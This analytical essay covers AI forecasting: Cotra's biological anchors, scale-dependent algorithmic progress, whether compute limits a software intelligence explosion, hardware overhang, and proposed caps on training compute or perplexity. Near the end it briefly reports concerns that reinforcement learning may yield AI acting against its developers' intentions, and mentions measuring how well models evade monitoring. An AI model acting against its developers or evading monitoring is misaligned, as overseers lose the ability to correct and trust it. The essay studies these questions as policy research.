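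The closest human equivalent of a training run is growing up. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time. Carlsmith's full range for the brain's speed gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. According to the research group Epoch AI, Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the middle estimate for a human upbringing and five times the top of the range. Larger runs may exist, since companies often disclose too little for Epoch AI to estimate their compute directly.

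Despite this advantage, Grok 4 could not replace a good human researcher. Perhaps the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith thinks. Otherwise, either the brain learns more efficiently than current AI, or it starts with a large inheritance from evolution that a newly initialised neural network lacks. In either of the last two cases, someone who knew how to reproduce that efficiency or inheritance could apparently build an AI researcher with less compute than companies already use. I think this is the best reason to believe that knowledge could still greatly reduce the compute required, though it doesn't tell us how hard that knowledge is to get.

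### Biological anchors

Cotra's report turned comparisons like this into a forecast. It estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train an AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and then when someone could afford that compute. Cotra could not estimate the compute directly, so she used six "biological anchors", each a different guess at the amount based on the brain. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the following medians and weights.

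| Anchor | Compute it points to | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A human brain growing up, from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
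| Genome | A brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is well above the 10^24 of the simple calculation, partly because human engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. The horizon is the amount of experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while a research project might take months to succeed or fail, so learning from whole projects would take far more compute. The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

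Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. She also assumed that computing prices would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would grow to at most 1% of the largest economy's output. Together these assumptions gave a median date of 2052.

The assumption about algorithmic progress turned out to matter most in Cotra's model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can't yet aim directly at an AI that transforms the world, as they can at an image benchmark, and because such an AI might need progress on several separate problems at once. She said she had spent less time on this assumption than on any other main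 part of the model.

Cotra estimated algorithmic progress at about 30% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this with an Epoch AI figure of 200%, or a threefold gain each year. Her estimate was based on progress in matching AlexNet's performance, which was an easy target by then, so it understated progress at the frontier. Because of this low rate and a smaller error in the growth of physical compute, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured figure was 10.7-fold.

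GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If the target is 10^35, effective compute has to grow by a factor of a trillion. By a rough calculation, this takes about 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, and about 12 if it grows 10.7 times a year. Correcting only the rate of software progress shortens the 22 years to 13, which is most of the difference.

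In 2025 John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030. The essay presents it as impressive that this date matches what people now expect, but the match is weak evidence because those people have been watching the same trends. The factor of 3 is also uncertain. Most of the shift from 2052 to 2030 was a correction to the estimate rather than a change in how hard the AI is to build.

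### Borrowing from the brain

Neuroscience can also contribute to AI methods. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and today's neural networks still consist of units that add up weighted inputs. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to simple patterns in one small part of the scene. Image-recognition networks, including AlexNet, use a similar arrangement. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever brings a reward, draws heavily on psychologists' experiments on animals.

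The principles AI has taken from brain science are broad, and most of them are old. The procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers came mainly from mathematics, and the Transformer came from engineers working on translation. Ideas from AI have also helped explain the brain. In the 1990s, neuroscientists recognised that the activity of dopamine cells resembled an error signal that reinforcement-learning researchers had already worked out for machines.

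The borrowed ideas also took a long time to become useful. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, many successful deep-learning algorithms existed for decades before researchers had enough compute to make them competitive. Knowledge may therefore not always substitute for compute, because an insight can make a method possible in principle but useless in practice until hardware improves.

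### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation would involve scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer. An emulated AI researcher would meet the entry requirement even if nobody understood how intelligence works.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one.

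Brain science has so far made the most progress in mapping the brain's wiring. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of adult fruit flies. They have also scanned several whole brains of larval zebrafish and are correcting the reconstructions. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for the zebrafish, largely because AI now does much of the tracing. This suggests that AI currently contributes at least as much to brain science as it gains from it.

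*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping a connectome will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so mapping its connectome would cost about $86 billion at that price, compared with $8.6 trillion at the zebrafish price of about $100 per neuron. Even the lower figure is probably optimistic, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled, and take more human labour to check.

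Recording what the neurons do is much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in any species, even *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers need such recordings because they can't yet predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and connections. Electron microscopes show little of the chemistry that determines how strong a synapse is or how easily a cell fires. No one knows which details a faithful copy must include. Hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the diffusion of signalling molecules might all matter. Emulation would therefore require a very detailed understanding of cells instead of an understanding of intelligence.

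Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Teams have run simplified networks approaching the size of the human brain on large clusters of chips. Memory and the connections between chips limit these simulations more than arithmetic does.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly and said it had uploaded a fly's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and controls a body in a physics simulator. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress".

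Two weeks later, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could drive a virtual fly's body as well. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes the result as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. Because a worm's wiring can move a virtual fly's legs, a walking virtual fly is poor evidence that the model works like a fly's brain. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests.

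Because even the emulation of a fly is still in dispute, a human emulation seems very unlikely to be the first artificial AI researcher. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Still, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people trying to emulate a brain might learn enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain.

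### Understanding and brute force

Bostrom also argues that the more hardware people have, the less they need to understand to build a machine intelligence. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to the book, illustrates this with a curve joining all the combinations of hardware and software that would play Go equally well.

The biological anchors suggest how far understanding could reduce the compute needed to reach human-level intelligence. Evolution worked without any understanding and, on Cotra's estimate, took about 10^41 FLOP. A child's brain, which starts with everything evolution found, takes about 10^24 FLOP. Understanding might therefore reduce the compute needed by up to 17 orders of magnitude.

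Spending alone can't reach the evolutionary estimate of 10^41 FLOP, so some scientific understanding has to make up the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. At those rates, it would take about 20 years to get from Grok 4's training run to 10^41 FLOP, and the cost of a run would rise more than 100 billion times.

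Current AI already relies heavily on brute force. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes training as an expensive alternative to programming. A programmer who can't write down how to tell a cat from a dog can show a network a million labelled pictures instead. Karnofsky thinks some parts of human reasoning could be out of reach of this approach, however much compute it gets, but wouldn't bet on it. Cotra's dates would be too early only if AI needed more breakthroughs than researchers can produce in several decades, with a great deal of money and talent behind them.

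Nobody knows how many more breakthroughs AI needs before it can build smarter AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Why a research ban?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI might be one breakthrough away, or five. If important insights arrive once a decade on average, one would take about ten years and five about fifty. Counting past insights doesn't help much, because we don't know how many are needed in total.

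Experience since 2010 suggests, though not decisively, that AI needs few further insights. In that year, Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, not just faster chips. The Transformer was a new insight, but since then much of the improvement has come from using far more compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the long-run trends bent only twice, around 2010, when training runs began to grow faster, and around 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. It finds no sign so far of the kind of new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected to overturn Cotra's calculations. We would see smooth trends if no insight were missing, but we would also see them for a while if the current approach were heading for a limit.

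### Secrets and forgotten methods

The entry requirement can't rise as long as people remember the best known method. But no single developer knows every method, so each faces its own requirement, which depends on what it has discovered, what it has read and whom it has hired. That requirement may be much higher than it would be for someone who knew everything the developers know between them.

Secrecy about algorithms can make companies waste compute, and Grok 4 may be an example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had. If so, its developers used a good deal of compute that those improvements would have saved. Secrecy also hides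 failures, so several companies may each spend money to learn that the same idea doesn't work.

But secrets in AI don't seem to last long. The Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. These lags don't prove that the methods leaked, because a follower can rediscover a method, or train on the leader's outputs without learning the method.

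Published models also make it harder for the world to lose an ability. Almost half of the large models in an Epoch AI survey had downloadable weights, the internal numbers that training produces. If the developer of one of these models went bankrupt, other people could still run it and train new models on its output. They might not be able to make another from scratch, because weights don't include the training recipe. The largest models are mostly closed, so a war or a collapse would be most likely to destroy the methods closest to the frontier.

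Governments could try to stop the spread of knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw research into more efficient AI algorithms, which they consider as dangerous as better hardware. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, but expect a ban on publishing new algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Even a ban that effective would only slow or stop the fall in the entry requirement, not reverse it, because thousands of people already know how to train a Transformer.

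## Whether algorithms can keep improving without more computing power

If computing power stopped growing, algorithms might also improve more slowly, because part of the software progress measured so far may have depended on ever larger training runs. Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Researchers may also need large test runs to find out which algorithms work. Both problems could affect a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens without new hardware.

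### Gains that grow with scale

An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run. If the old method takes C FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one takes C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For an improvement that works equally well at every scale, f(C) is constant, so a gain of 2 in a run of 10^15 FLOP is still 2 in a run of 10^25. For a scale-dependent improvement, the gain could be 2 in the smaller run and 1,000 in the larger, an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

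In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older alternatives, one at a time, to see how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

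They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes to find out whether the gap widened. For each type of network they fitted a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could avoid, A is a constant and C is the training compute. A larger α means that the error falls faster as compute grows. The Transformer's α was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. If we set the two errors equal and solve for compute, the Transformer's gain turns out to be proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Its advantage therefore nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

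These exponents come from a revised version of the paper. In the 2025 version, the advantage grew faster. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports that the advantage was about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers divide their compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favoured larger models. Under it, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the model about 29 times larger but train it on 3.5 times more text. In 2022, work on a model called Chinchilla showed that both should grow about equally, so by roughly 10 times each. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives formulas that put the gain from this correction at 1.2 times for 10^20 FLOP of compute and 3.7 times for 1.3 × 10^22. The larger amount is the 2023 value of a trend across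 notable AI models, although the largest training runs that year used far more. Both gains assume that developers had been following the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models.

According to Forethought, the 2025 version of the paper found that algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155 times more efficient if every training run stays at 10^18 FLOP. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer. The revised paper lowers the total to 3,360 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and to roughly 20 times at a fixed 10^16 FLOP. The 20-fold gain is smaller than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, would bring in ten years.

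Measured algorithmic progress can therefore be fast even when nobody is inventing new algorithms. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but on the paper's assumptions they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so they show no improvement by that comparison. If the company's compute stopped growing, the measured improvement over the LSTM would also stop.

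### How far to trust the result

The weakest part of this analysis is the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments in the 2025 version used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Ho objects that the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, their total of 3,360 could range from 485 to 35,860. They also concede that LSTMs might do better at large sizes if researchers tuned them, as many have done for Transformers.

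The paper may also underestimate how much other improvements depend on scale. It gives mixture of experts a constant gain of 2 times, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain is larger and grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20 times at 10^20. The studies disagree on the size of the effect, since the second finds a much larger gain with a hundredth of the compute. The benefit of data filtering may instead shrink with scale. In one study, filtering helped small training runs but became less useful as compute grew, until the best choice was not to filter at all.

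The experiments' biggest gap is that they don't cover post-training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training. Forethought suspects that reasoning training is scale-dependent as well. A model too weak to solve any of its practice problems can't learn from them, and small models seem to stop improving at a lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how the gain from this training changes with compute, which would be hard because the result also depends on all the earlier stages of training.

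Ho points out that AI became more capable over the year before his 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. If he is right, at least some software progress can continue when training runs stop growing. However, companies were still adding compute for experiments during that year.

### Compute for experiments

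Researchers can't always tell from a small test whether an algorithm will work in a large model. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other innovations work only at large scale. For example, reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it.

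Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divides algorithmic advances by whether researchers need large amounts of compute to see their benefits. The benefits of compute-independent advances appear in small models and persist or increase in larger ones, while compute-dependent advances do little for small models and may even harm them. Josephson's team tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with about a tenth of the original's parameters, and three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of 3.5. In its survey of published work, the team credited the Transformer, which it classed as compute-dependent, with a gain of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, nearly all of it from the Transformer and its derivatives.

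The Transformer is an awkward example of a compute-dependent advance, however. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which an H100 chip running at peak speed performs in half a second. By Josephson's own definition, this would make it compute-independent. Developers needed huge training runs to get the Transformer's full benefit, but they apparently did not need them to notice that it was better. The test makes this advantage look somewhat easier to discover than it was in 2017, because it used a modern Transformer with years of later refinements and the people running it already knew which design to try.

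Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, became important only when models grew. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint, so its benefits were easy to miss. Josephson's team found no training gain from it in their small model.

A company with limited hardware can still make considerable progress. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson credits DeepSeek's algorithms, but adds that the most valuable algorithms work best at scale. DeepSeek's final training run was still enormous by the standards of a few years earlier, so it doesn't show progress with little compute.

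### Can research labour replace research compute?

If AI systems take over AI research, the supply of research labour could grow very quickly while the supply of compute for experiments stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well labour could make up for the missing compute. They start from a production function, an equation that relates what an industry produces to what it uses:

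dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, whether human or artificial, and F combines them into a total amount of research effort. The exponent φ determines how much existing progress helps or hinders the next discovery. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way, and θ sets the overall speed. F has a form that economists often use:

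F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ sets the weight of compute relative to labour, but the important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and compute limits research effort however much labour there is. An explosion would then require φ to be greater than 1. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

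The researchers estimate σ from how AI companies respond to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more compute per employee if it can easily replace labour with compute, but not if it needs the two in fixed proportions. The researchers collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about 28% more compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

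Their other model replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This makes sense if researchers have to test their ideas at nearly full scale. This model gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two models give different results because a unit of compute became much cheaper over the decade, while a nearly full-scale experiment became more expensive as the largest models grew.

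The data do not clearly show which model is right. The researchers knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that it was the same for every company and year. This assumption especially weakens the second model, because the number of near-frontier experiments depends on that ratio. The baseline result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. A different method lowered σ from 2.58, which indicates substitutes, to 0.89, which is just within the range for complements.

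### The ceiling with fixed compute

If compute and labour are complements, it is easy to calculate how much unlimited labour would help. Take an elasticity of 0.83, which makes (σ − 1)/σ equal to −0.2. Give compute and labour equal weights of 0.5, count today's amount of each as 1, and assume that the speed of progress is proportional to research effort. With compute fixed, the speed is

(0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2))^(−5)

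Labour, L, and research speed are both set to 1 today. With 1,000 times as much labour, L^(−0.2) is about 0.25 and research goes about 10 times as fast. With 100,000 times as much, it goes about 20 times as fast. As L grows without limit, the term containing L^(−0.2) approaches zero and the speed approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), shows how sensitive this ceiling is to the elasticity:

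| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed with unlimited labour (today = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no ceiling |

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion have pointed to an elasticity of about 0.7 in US manufacturing. If the same figure held for AI research, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up that research only about sixfold, and progress would slow again as discoveries became harder. With a ceiling of 32 times the current speed, researchers could make a year's progress every eleven days, at least until the next discoveries took more work.

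Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, but an explosion could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually find new ways of working that suit whatever they have most of. A factory might need decades to reorganise, whereas fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

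The estimates from manufacturing also describe the effect of adding more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. These are only a few people's guesses, but the result suggests that better researchers can make much more progress with the same chips. They can choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models.

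One of Davidson's objections is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same hardware. Experiments and AI labour would then grow together, and neither would have to limit the other.

One objection is that algorithmic progress depends on the number of experiments near the frontier, which better algorithms may not increase because larger models take more compute to test. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

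This is a fair point, but scale-dependent improvements weaken it. If much of the measured progress came from using the Transformer in ever larger training runs, progress would have looked steady even if researchers were making fewer important discoveries. Josephson adds that the leading companies now consider a test on hundreds of H100 chips a small experiment. It is small compared with the training of GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than most researchers had a few years earlier.

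Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In this range, a shortage of compute has little effect until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year without new hardware.

Ho came to a more sceptical conclusion in 2026. Some existing models of a software intelligence explosion count only research effort, and others include compute for experiments, but he knows of none that explicitly treats larger training runs as a source of software progress. He considers this an important omission, because if larger runs produced some of the past gains, the models overstate researchers' contribution. Several models also err in the other direction by relying on an estimate of software progress that Ho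 now considers too low. On balance, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the question, but he doesn't think the shortage of compute rules it out. He gives a probability of about 15% to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which is still within Davidson's range.

Scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely, as Forethought explains. If each level of compute makes new algorithms worthwhile, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers will find at the next level. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might have many discoveries available that are useless at 10^27. This weakens the argument that an AI workforce with no new hardware should expect slower progress than the usual figures suggest, which rests on the finding that the efficiency of algorithms doubled about every 13 months, instead of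 every 7, when compute was fixed at 10^18 FLOP.

This second argument is much more speculative, because it relies on algorithms that nobody has found. It also gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion at today's level of compute. If it is correct, hardware and knowledge would have to advance together before software improvements alone could drive further progress.

### Limits on compute and research

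Governments could try to prevent an intelligence explosion by banning training runs above a fixed size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty that Forethought discusses, sets the maximum at 10^24 FLOP. But better algorithms let developers do more within any fixed cap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, about half the compute used for Grok 4. The proposed treaty would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, although it calls this "controversial and normally a bad idea".

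Yudkowsky and Soares support a research ban for a similar reason. On their website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they warn that another breakthrough like the Transformer could make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence. If consumer hardware were enough to build it, governments would need far more intrusive controls, and these would fail sooner.

A cap on the size of training runs should last longer if most algorithmic improvements depend on scale, because developers would lose the part of the gain that comes from using existing algorithms in larger runs. Forethought concludes that a cap would be more effective than people have estimated, and that there would be less need to ban research. For example, if efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3 each year, five years of progress would make a capped run equivalent to only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP with today's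 methods.

This doesn't make a cap on training compute safe, because developers could still improve their data and post-training, or train small models on the output of larger ones that existed before the cap. Recent evidence also suggests that a cap can miss important models if governments set it too high. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. A cap at that level would have allowed all of these models.

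The opposite policy would let training runs grow but slow research on algorithms. *AI 2040*, another plan that Forethought discusses, would allow runs to reach 10^32 FLOP in 2035. Scale-dependence makes the limits on research harder to enforce, because larger runs make good algorithms more obvious. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, someone who tried one today could not overlook its advantage even if they built it badly, because it might still be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, while a good one would be 1,000 times more efficient.

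### Limiting capability instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely options. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Better algorithms don't weaken this limit the way they weaken a cap on compute, because a company that reaches the limit with a tenth of the compute still has to stop there.

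OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity to show how new abilities appeared as it fell. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He thinks AI-driven research could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, which is partly why he wants companies to agree on limits now.

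Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three problems with using this measure as a limit. The most serious is that it ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pre-training. The Chinese report gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

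| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, explains that a company could change its training to worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some real text. An auditor would notice this trick immediately but might miss a subtler one.

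A limit on pre-training alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would rather combine perplexity with measures of what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The last measure comes closest to the self-sustaining condition, but is much harder to reduce to a single number that companies can agree on.

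Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because they think companies could correct its faults over time. They worry more that, while the limit was in force, companies would still have a strong incentive to look for better algorithms, even if they couldn't yet use them to train stronger models. Someone might steal these algorithms, or a company might abandon the agreement and use several years of discoveries at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer an agreement that also restricts research on pre-training algorithms.

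## Whether a late breakthrough would make the take-off faster

Hardware can pile up while researchers wait for a discovery, just as discoveries could pile up under the kind of agreement Larsen and colleagues discuss. A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a newly discovered method can use at once. If the last insight needed to build an AI researcher comes late, its discoverers may be able to run a huge number of copies of that AI almost immediately.

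*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had used to predict AI within decades. In one version, from Sandberg's summary *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), chips reach the power of a human brain by, say, 2040, human-level AI follows within 30 years, and it sets off an intelligence explosion by 2070. Critics usually attack the middle step, because people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program an AI.

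Shulman and Sandberg found that better hardware had helped a lot in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a matching improvement in AI. They suspected that research has serial bottlenecks. Some ideas have to wait for the results of earlier experiments, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten.

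If hardware is the limit, researchers know how to build a human-level AI before they have enough computing power to run it. They build it as soon as the hardware allows, so it takes up nearly all their computing power. Little is left for more copies, and the intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as the hardware does. If insight is the limit, hardware passes the level that a human-level AI needs and keeps improving for years. Whoever finds the insight can then run many copies of the AI, or a few very fast ones. Sandberg concludes that an early Singularity would probably be gradual and a late one abrupt, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

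On this argument, steady algorithmic progress brings the Singularity forward but may also make it less abrupt, because hardware has less time to accumulate. Sandberg considered an abrupt Singularity more dangerous, since society would be unprepared and developers would be tempted to neglect safety to get there first. Slowing chip improvement would reduce the overhang, but he doubted that anyone would want to do it. If algorithm research were banned while chips kept accumulating, anyone who later broke the ban would have more hardware to use.

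### What the extra copies are worth

Suppose a company's computers could run 10 copies of a human-level AI today, if someone knew how to build one. If the company's computing power doubles ten times before anyone learns how, it will be able to run 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 copies. Ten doublings take twenty years if computing power doubles every two years, or five years if it grows fourfold a year, as the computing power used in the largest training runs does.

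Having 1,024 times as many researchers doesn't make research 1,024 times as fast, because they duplicate work and wait for one another. A calculation in the discussion of a post by the AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen corrects for this by raising the number of workers to the power of 0.7, a method taken from Tom Davidson's model of take-off. Since 1,024^0.7 is 128, the extra copies would help about as much as making the original ten work 128 times faster. The calculation was for a workforce that doubles in a year, so the correction may be badly wrong for one that grows a thousandfold.

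The company would also have more computing power for experiments. The same discussion includes a guess that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If that relationship held over a much wider range, 1,024 times more compute would make the same number of researchers about 16 times faster. The shortage of compute that might slow research after an early breakthrough would therefore be less severe after a late one.

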